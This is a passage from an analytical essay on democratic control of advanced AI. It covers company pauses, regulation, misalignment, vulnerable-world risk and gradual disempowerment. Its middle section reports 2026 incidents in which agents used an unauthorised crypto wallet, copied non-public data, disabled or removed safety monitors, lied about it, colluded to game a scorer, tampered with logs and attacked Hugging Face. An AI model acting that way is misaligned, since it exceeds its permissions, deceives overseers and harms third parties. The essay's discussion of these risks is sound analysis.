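Masley similarly objects to letting the public choose a chatbot's values. More Americans think well of Jefferson Davis, who led the slave-owning Confederacy, than think badly of him, and Masley is glad that the leading models disagree. People who want public oversight often dislike the public's views too. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on Google's outside ethics board, which had nine members and no power to block anything. It fell apart within a week, after campaigners objected to a conservative member. This is a serious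 problem for Kasy's remedy, because a public that controlled AI objectives might choose some that Kasy would hate. Several rival models with different values would suit a divided society better than one model approved by the majority.

None of this applies to risks that fall on everyone. The Catholics in Masley's town can ignore the mosque, but an explosives store on the same plot would endanger them, and a vote to keep explosives away from houses would oppress nobody. Masley himself thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and he supports interventions against AI's gravest risks that he would reject for normal technology. He says he has no interest in what values the Taliban think a chatbot should have, but that he would revisit the question if AI came to run all of society.

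The same data centre can answer a student's questions and train the next, more dangerous model, and the student's subscription helps pay for that training. A law that closed the data centre would take a harmless product from people who want it. To avoid this, the law would have to separate the two uses, for example by forbidding training runs above a certain size and leaving existing models alone. Common Dreams takes a similar position. It calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models, but opposes an indiscriminate halt that would also affect hospitals and universities.

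Masley's worry about majorities also applies when the majority favours building advanced AI. If 55 per cent of voters, expecting to share the profits, approve a project that might kill everyone, the other 45 per cent have to run a risk they rejected. Forcing that risk on a minority is much worse than taking away their chatbot. A pluralist should therefore want more than a bare majority before anyone takes such a risk, as many constitutions require for an amendment.

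### Who decides now

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents look for other ways out, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were enough, and when to start again. Its board could have overruled the managers, but no outside body had to approve the restart.

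The company also decided alone to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Less than two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Holding back a model during fierce commercial competition is slight evidence against the claim that investors always set the agenda. But no American regulator had a clear power to stop the managers from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

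The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to coordinate the speed of AI development, and Altman agreed with him. Outsiders might be able to overrule the companies here, but only to make them go faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. If the plaintiffs win, a court could forbid rivals to slow down together. Members of the public have no matching right to sue on the grounds that they never agreed to the risk.

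On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In December the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the oversight committee is part of its own board. Congress could replace the accord with a law, but until it does, a signatory that breaks the accord faces little more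 than embarrassment.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk, and can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can overrule the Commission, and the elected European Parliament can dismiss it. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the Commission might have been able to take it off the European market. But these powers concern sales in Europe, so they would do little to stop an American company from building a system and using it in the United States.

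American states have made their own rules. Illinois requires safety audits, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A state can penalise a company that ignores these duties, but requiring audits or reports falls far short of requiring a licence to build. Congress could overrule the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose first version would have barred states from adding new duties in three areas, including audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors has since proposed a version that would keep stronger state laws in force. The White House has tried to override state laws without Congress, through an executive order and a lawsuit against Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy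 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the president has no authority to do this. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but the company could go ahead until the Secretary intervened. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closer to what Lazar and Pascal want, because it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Neither bill is law. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the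 Senate if every member votes, so the president could block either bill unless many Republicans supported it.

Voters have had a more direct say over data centres. In the same elections, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. But a company that loses such a vote can build in another county, and the voters learn nothing about which models it will train there. These measures can protect a local water supply, but they give voters little chance of deciding whether anyone builds superhuman AI.

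### Measuring the public's power

The ladder devised by Ovadya and colleagues helps to compare these arrangements. It runs from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where the democratic system governs itself. OpenAI's pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra were at level 0. The White House accord is also at level 0, because none of its four layers of checks involves the public. The data-centre ballots are at about level 3, because their results are binding, but only on where a company may build. Europe is harder to place. Elected representatives helped to write a law that binds the companies, but officials apply it to each model, and ordinary citizens have no more part in those decisions than they would at OpenAI.

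A process can have a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts should stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, but nobody designed the board to represent Meta's users. Its non-binding advice on Meta's general policies is at level 1, as are Meta's Community Forums, which are meant to be representative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its power. They ask whether the participants are representative, informed and hard to manipulate, whether the company can bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 suggests that binding the company may be the hardest of these to achieve, because a promise to obey a citizens' assembly is unreliable if staff and investors can remove the directors who keep it.

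The best-known public demand for a say over superintelligence is hard to place on the ladder. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. The second condition makes this a demand for authorisation as well as for guardrails, but the statement does not specify whose support counts, how much is enough, or who measures it. If a government only had to consult an opinion poll, the public would be at level 1. A binding referendum would put the public at level 3, or at level 4 if the scientific consensus triggered the referendum automatically. By contrast, the Sanders and Casar bill sets a precise condition, but Congress could meet it by creating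 an agency that most people distrusted.

Some of the companies' defenders will object that any of this would be too slow. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes can be fast if somebody invests in better ones, and that companies can experiment faster than legislatures. That may be true of rules about persuasion, but it is less convincing in an emergency, since a citizens' assembly usually needs several weekends and OpenAI's whole pause lasted 11 days. A law could instead let an official halt a training run within hours and require a public process only before it resumed. OpenAI would then have waited months instead of days, which would have been a major loss if its repairs were good but a minor one if they were not.

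## The objection that misaligned AI is dangerous whoever governs

A law that lets an official order a halt to a training run protects nobody if the AI keeps running. Suppose the public won every reform it could ask for, so that an elected assembly owned the only advanced AI in the world, chose its aims by a fair vote, and could vote at any time to switch it off. If the AI were misaligned and capable enough to prevent anyone from switching it off, the assembly's votes would affect it no more than the five owners' orders would.

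The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Democratic control of an AI requires human control of it.
- No human controls a misaligned superhuman AI.
- So once a misaligned superhuman AI is running, nobody has democratic control of it, and who governs makes no difference to what it does.

The claim that democratic control requires human control is hard to deny, because voters cannot reverse a decision if the AI does not comply with the vote. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone would control a misaligned superhuman AI, since that is a prediction about machines that do not exist yet. The objection's conclusion applies only after someone has switched the AI on.

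### Why good owners might not be enough

The best-known case for the prediction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its central claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

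AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) argues that engineers can see how a modern AI behaves in training, but not what drives it has acquired. They start with billions of random numbers and adjust each one slightly, over and over, until the system gives good answers, rather than designing its behaviour piece by piece. Evolution led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a liking for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might discover, once it had the power, that it could get more approval by drugging them.

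Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anybody. People cut down the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and most of them wish orangutans no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't say how a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and it still beats every human player.

This reasoning does not depend on the builder's character. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, rejects the hope that responsible people could make superintelligence safe by building it first, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." It argues that AI engineers are in a worse position than the operators at Chernobyl. Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had a safety manual, although they neglected it, whereas AI engineers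 have no such manual.

The comparison with evolution is a reason to worry about misaligned AI, but it is only weak evidence that AI will be misaligned, because engineers can test a system, examine the numbers inside it and retrain it. Evolution had no equivalent way to inspect a brain. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, discusses an essay by Belrose and Pope, who think AI is easy to control partly for this reason. Bowkis replies that even a small failure rate would be alarming if one failure could be catastrophic. He adds that upbringing doesn't work reliably in humans either, since politicians who know the rules still take bribes.

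Other sceptics doubt the evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but suggest that it doesn't give the evidence needed to support its title. They have a stake in the question, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the case unproven.

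These doubts weaken the book's argument more than the objection. The prediction in its title, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, requires misalignment to be almost certain. The objection holds even if only one superhuman AI in ten is misaligned, because an elected assembly would have no control over that one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who warn of an existential threat claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is probable.

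A better reason to resist the objection is that engineers may still be able to shut down a misaligned AI, even one much better than any person at chemistry and programming. It would then matter a great deal who could order the shutdown. The objection applies in full only to an AI that can defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

### What developers' own agents did in 2026

Several of OpenAI's agents went beyond what their developers had authorised in 2026. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 incidents on the company's reporting page, most of them from May or June, and describes four from June in detail. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two more from October. The table lists five of these incidents and the attack on Hugging Face.

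| Date in 2026 | What happened | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | A model bought something it needed for a task, using a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. | OpenAI identified the payment in September. |
| June | An agent with a task of finding public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, and copied 147,451 rows of non-public data. | The agent kept its access after the changes had gone, and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. |
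| June | An agent copied 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. | The AI that marked the task did not consistently flag the behaviour. |
| 7–13 July | OpenAI's agents cheated on a test and broke into Hugging Face. | About 1,200 agents, supposedly separate, had used an unsanctioned way to communicate. |
| 3 October | An agent with an instruction not to send chat messages switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. | OpenAI could not say whether the agent was overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring. |
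| 6 October | An agent removed its own monitor while copying code. | It told the programmer that it had not. |

Stokel-Walker reported in August that a British safety evaluation had found agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout the test in only four hours. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay published by Planned Obsolescence, one investigator called the incident "a major warning shot"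 and said that it might be the last one people get.

Nobody has firmly established why the agents did this. According to Financiarul, Yoshua Bengio suggested in September, as a hypothesis, that training may have rewarded it. If a scoring program doesn't detect that an agent has cheated, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes the agent more likely to cheat next time. The hospital-bed case fits this explanation, because the AI that marked the task accepted some of the answers. METR's open questions, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the planned repairs will work. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI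 had still not disclosed everything about the attack.

The incidents are good evidence for the premise that democratic control requires human control. If a parliament had owned OpenAI in June, it could not have voted to stop the cryptocurrency payment, because it too would not have known about the payment until September unless it had insisted on better monitoring.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that nobody could control a misaligned superhuman AI. People eventually discovered what the agents had done and stopped the attack. In the cases where the agents' purpose is clearest, they were trying to finish a task or get a good score, which is bad behaviour but not a secret plan against humanity. The number of incidents also means little without knowing how many thousands or millions of tasks the agents completed properly. However, the list contains only cases that somebody noticed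 and would omit an agent that hid its actions perfectly, so it is not very reassuring that people caught every agent on it.

### Dangerous knowledge from an obedient AI

Another version of the objection doesn't depend on misalignment. Even if every AI obeyed its owners, and every owner were accountable to the public, AI might help people discover a cheap and simple way to kill billions. Good government and good engineering might then fail to prevent a catastrophe.

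In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than care.

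Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt, the government might close every university physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. After a few explosions, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. Even in this outcome, which Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities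 would be lost. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, policing of small groups is weak, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including, for a few, a wish to destroy everything. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Devastation on that scale is not necessarily an existential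 catastrophe, so he defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

In the easy nukes example, democracy would not be enough to prevent mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the penalty. At one in a million, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and a country of 60 million would have 60, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship. Bostrom suggests that making people kinder, so that there were half as many would-be destroyers, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon could still cause the catastrophe.

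The physicist Michael Nielsen applies this idea to AI in three essays. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he calls a simple, cheap method of causing a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He expects people to discover one eventually, and expects superintelligence to bring the discovery forward by speeding up science. An entirely obedient system could do enormous damage if it worked for Vladimir Putin, or for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen therefore argues that the fundamental issue is the power such machines would confer, whether people or the machines use it.

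Nielsen does not expect alignment to solve this problem. Understanding nature deeply enough to cure diseases also means understanding how to cause them, just as quantum mechanics made both modern medicine and nuclear weapons possible. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but an army may want a version without those limits. He also cites researchers who cheaply removed an open model's safeguards. He thinks alignment research can even increase the danger, because it makes AI more polite and useful, so more people buy it, and the money pays for more powerful AI.

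He admits that he cannot prove that recipes for ruin exist. Any example a human could describe in detail would show only what humans can already discover, and publishing it would be irresponsible. These reasons are reasonable, but they leave readers with little to test. Still, an expert can badly underestimate a new technology. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

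Nielsen goes too far when he writes that, if the machines' destructive power is great enough, "it doesn't matter whether human beings control the systems or not." The world would be much safer if one careful laboratory had a superintelligence and kept its most dangerous discoveries secret than if every cult had a copy. He partly accepts this, because he thinks several parties will build superintelligence unless one organisation achieves "totalitarian dominance". Such dominance would itself risk an existential catastrophe, even if it prevented the one that could follow from several parties having superintelligence.

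Bostrom's remedy carries the same danger. To stabilise a world with easy weapons, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and if it detects anything suspicious, officers send police or a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. Bostrom says he has not weighed the arguments against such a system. One of them is the earlier objection that an authoritarian state could take it over.

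### The decision to build comes first

Who governs may decide whether a misaligned superintelligence is ever built, even if it could ignore everyone afterwards. Until it is built, people can still vote, pass laws and close data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this too. According to *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders have not recognised the danger, which matters only if their decisions can make a difference. They also take hope from humanity's survival of the Cold War and the international effort to repair the ozone layer.

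Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They combine the human right to life with the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. If this is right, a government would need more than a popular vote to justify doing nothing. But lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle means, and as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, no international framework yet deals with the risk of extinction from AI.

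Refusal is hard to rely on because it must hold everywhere and for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments or companies could build superintelligence and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that all ten hold back is about 37 per cent over ten years and less than 1 per cent over fifty. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten hold back for fifty years, each one's annual chance of building it would have to fall to about one in 4,700.

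This calculation assumes that each possible builder decides independently. It overstates the risk if builders inspect each other and punish cheating, but understates it if one builder's start prompts others to follow. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race would itself make loss of control more likely. The number of possible builders may also grow as computing becomes cheaper. A democracy that refused to build superintelligence would protect its own citizens only if it could persuade or compel everyone else to refuse.

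However, the refusal might not have to last forever. If people needed thirty years to learn how to align a superintelligence, a thirty-year ban would be enough, at least against misalignment. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress is unrealistic, but he supports holding back particularly dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. His reason is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter. For example, a new virus does less harm to a population that already has immunity.

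Scientists have occasionally refused to build something dangerous. Nielsen describes how researchers gave up work on "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, after concluding that the bacteria might spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. The example is encouraging, but researchers rather than voters made the decision, and they gave up much smaller profits than AI companies expect.

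Political control over the decision also does not guarantee that the decision will be correct. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield six megatons, and it yielded fifteen. A few years earlier, physicists had calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. A similar mistake in that calculation might have killed everyone. Bostrom has a category for such disasters, in which people cooperate perfectly but go ahead because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the risks. A world parliament could make the same mistake about AI, and good government would help only if it gave doubters the time and money to find the error.

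### Who pays when safety fails

Who governs could also affect whether the AI is misaligned. Alignment takes effort, and people put more effort into preventing accidents when they suffer the consequences. Nielsen (*Which Future?*, 2026) calls the care that companies take for commercial reasons "market-supplied safety". It works very well in aviation, where accidents kill customers immediately and publicly, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty over fifty years. But it works badly for asbestos and air pollution, where the damage appears slowly or affects people who never bought the product.

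Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would gain $10 billion by releasing a system before its safety tests are complete, and that early release carries the same one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone as the training run in the earlier example. The company's expected financial loss is $1 billion, so early release makes financial sense for it. But even if each life is valued at $10,000, which is far too low, the eight million expected deaths are a loss of $80 billion, so a government that counted those lives would reject early release.

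The company's directors would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that owners of a polluting factory often lack. Nielsen makes this point when he rejects greed as the main explanation for disagreement about AI risk. But the directors would receive much of the profit and make up only a tiny fraction of the dead, and those who think the danger is imaginary won't feel threatened.

The 2026 incidents suggest this problem is real. The July attack hit Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had not agreed to be a target. Better monitoring would have cost OpenAI money, but outsiders bore some of the harm from its absence. A regulator acting for those outsiders could require the monitoring or make the company pay for the damage. Financial penalties would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them, so the regulator would have to act before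 the accident.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that effort is useless if nobody knows what to do. A government can make an airline inspect its planes because engineers know what cracks look like, but it cannot make an AI company follow a safety manual that nobody has written. This reply is strong if alignment is nearly infeasible, but weak if alignment is only difficult and expensive, because more research, better tests and more patience would then reduce the danger. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, it is worth giving the people at risk more influence over safety, but reckless to treat that influence as a substitute for knowing how to align AI.

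### States and companies as superhuman agents

Geoffrey Hinton has worried that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bowkis replies that people already control agents with superhuman abilities, namely states and large corporations. No individual could build an airliner or fight a world war, but a state or a company can organise thousands of people to do so. The political theorist David Runciman compares states, corporations and AI in his book *The Handover* (2023).

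Bowkis does not claim that this control is perfect. A few individuals usually exercise it through another powerful organisation, as when one state sanctions another or the European Union regulates a social media company. He therefore suggests setting AI systems against each other. In a method called debate, two equally capable AIs argue before a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's lies. The method works only if lies are easier to expose than to get away with, and Bowkis concedes that human judges may be unable to follow a debate between very capable systems.

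The comparison with states and companies offers limited reassurance, because they depend on people, who can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and a state cannot kill everyone without destroying itself. A superintelligence running on machines might have none of these constraints. Even with them, states have fought two world wars and built enough nuclear weapons to devastate civilisation.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can follow a minister's reasons, and a legislature can judge whether a central bank has done its job. A superintelligence, however, would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligence with limited legal authority against six requirements, including accountability and the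 ability to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, but Rost finds no institutional solution to the other two: citizens could not understand the AI's reasons, and they would be dominated by an agent permanently more capable than they are.

Rost also argues that safeguards which are normally independent would fail together. Suppose an auditor, a court and a newspaper each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a minister's crime. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all depend on the same experts to explain what a superintelligence is doing, and the experts have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all three might miss a crime by the superintelligence one time in ten. A fourth institution that relied on the same experts would barely help.

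Setting AIs against each other could restore some independence, provided they do not cooperate. The agents in July were supposed to work separately, but they collaborated on a large scale. Financiarul also reports that on 6 October an AI assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports. Debate might still work better, because debaters benefit from each other's failures, while the July agents had similar tasks and no reason to expose one another. But people would have to design that rivalry and test it before trusting it with a superintelligence.

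### Which reading the objection defeats

The objection defeats the exclusive reading. An elected assembly would be in much greater danger from a misaligned AI it could not stop than from one it could, even though the same people would be in charge. The same is true in the easy nukes example, which involves no AI. If glass and batteries had been enough to make a nuclear bomb, the governments of 1933 would have faced a far worse future with the same leaders. Neither example has to be likely, because on the exclusive reading the technology does not matter at all.

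The causal reading is still defensible, but a defender has to specify when control matters. Voters may have no influence over a misaligned superintelligence once it is running, but they could greatly influence whether anybody builds it, how long the builders test it, and who is liable for their mistakes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about current techniques, nearly all the value of political control lies in the power to refuse to build superintelligence, as in the earlier example where alignment was nearly infeasible. If alignment is difficult but possible, control over safety work also matters.

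The constitutive reading is a claim about what counts as a catastrophe, so the objection doesn't refute it. A misaligned AI that killed no one but permanently took over every important decision would end democracy as surely as the five owners could. But supporters of this reading have to be especially wary of Bostrom's collars and of a single organisation with a monopoly on superintelligence, because either might prevent extinction while permanently ending self-government.

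## The objection that competition leaves nobody in control

Several companies and at least two governments are competing over AI, and none of them can set the pace alone. Asking who controls the key collective decisions assumes that someone does. That would be true if the world had only one advanced AI, whether it belonged to five owners or to an elected assembly. But if competition forces every participant to do things that none of them would choose, replacing the people in charge may change very little.

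Suppose the five owners quarrel, and each starts a separate company with a perfectly obedient AI. One of them wants to approve every large decision herself, and it takes her a day to read a proposal. Her rivals' AIs decide in seconds, so her customers leave. To save the company, she tells her AI to stop asking for approval. A few years later she no longer understands most of what her company does. The AI would stop if she told it to, but then the company would fail and the other four would divide up its business. All five owners still control their own AIs, and nobody has seized power, but none of them can steer the industry they have created together.

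### Losing influence in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment when it happens to a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work and the thinking, so an institution that treated them too badly would stop functioning. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI took over the work, institutions would no longer need people, and votes and purchases would lose much of their force.

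In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP is paid to workers. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and a growing share of economic activity might serve AI systems rather than people.

People could lose influence in this way while becoming richer. In an invented example, human spending makes up 95 per cent of an economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while activity that serves only AI systems makes up the other 5 per cent and grows by 20 per cent a year. After thirty years people spend 81 per cent more, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 13 per cent. After fifty years it is below 1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and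 energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. People might get little warning from their wages, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to each other could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later get other companies' models to adopt the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

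Like the rulers of the automated economy described earlier, states would need fewer taxpayers, workers and soldiers, but here politicians may sincerely want to protect people's jobs. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he does not particularly fear one party taking power and keeping it. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, a state that allowed them today's freedoms would collapse, so whichever party won would restrict those freedoms.

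People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would make them richer still. People might also find it harder to organise if most of their news and entertainment came from AI. Problems in the economy, the state and culture would each make it harder for people to fix the others.

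This argument explains how people could lose influence, but not how likely that is. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, including from causes other than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, gradual disempowerment is partly complete when alignment fails or something takes over much faster.

### Collapse instead of decline

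Another gradual route to catastrophe ends instead in a collapse that nobody can reverse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative account, smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes the collapse. For example, fake news might destroy trust in government while cyberattacks damage the banks. A financial crisis that society would once have survived could then cause it to collapse.

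In Kasirzadeh's catastrophe, civilisation collapses. After gradual disempowerment, factories and power stations might run better than ever, and people might live comfortably without any influence over society's direction. Stronger banks and backup power supplies would help to prevent a collapse, but they would not stop a well-run society from ceasing to need its citizens.

Kasirzadeh argues that her account can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about surveillance, misinformation and other present harms, since those harms could eventually lead to extinction. Her account gives the industry's critics a better basis for calling present harms "existential" than simply asserting it, but they would still have to show that a particular harm makes an irreversible collapse more likely.

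### Would people let it happen?

People may resist long before they lose their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that worsens the danger but ignore feedback that would restrain it, so society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of powerful AI to cause political movements and conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run on it. The resulting upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, could redirect or reverse AI development before the technology reached the predicted threshold.

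He is right that opposition exists, as the ballot measures against data centres show, but resistance would have to cover every place a company might go. Resistance might also make matters worse, because a frightened government could restrict protest, as Duvenaud predicts.

Wiblin raised a different doubt, that if people own all the AI, its profits should flow to them and make them richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would eventually lose even a small share, and in an economy hundreds of times larger, a small share could pay for great luxury. The comparison is also imperfect because the aristocrats lost ground to manufacturers, who could legally own factories, whereas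 an AI can own something only if people change the law or stop enforcing it.

Controlling one's own AI does not give a person control over what all the AIs do together, just as each driver in a traffic jam controls a car but none of them chose the jam. A sceptic might argue that if every AI obeys someone, the people it obeys must still have the power, so the real danger is either disobedient AI or power in too few hands. That doesn't follow, because the combined result may be one that none of those people chose.

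*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that gradual disempowerment is possible but guesses that it is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

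This is a fair point about deliberate handovers of control. A public that voted to let an AI run the hospitals, and could take them back, would still control them democratically. Competition removes that choice, because a hospital or country that kept its human managers would fall behind. A reversible handover would be much less dangerous than the permanent loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

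### Models and measurements

Economic models show which assumptions the argument needs. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI (2025)* simulates the spread of AGI through an economy under several theories of production. In the linear model, where AI can replace workers, it takes over the economy directly. In the Leontief model, where production needs inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry, AI expands much more slowly unless strict conditions for replacing people are met. In the von Thünen model, diminishing returns prevent AI from ever displacing all human labour.

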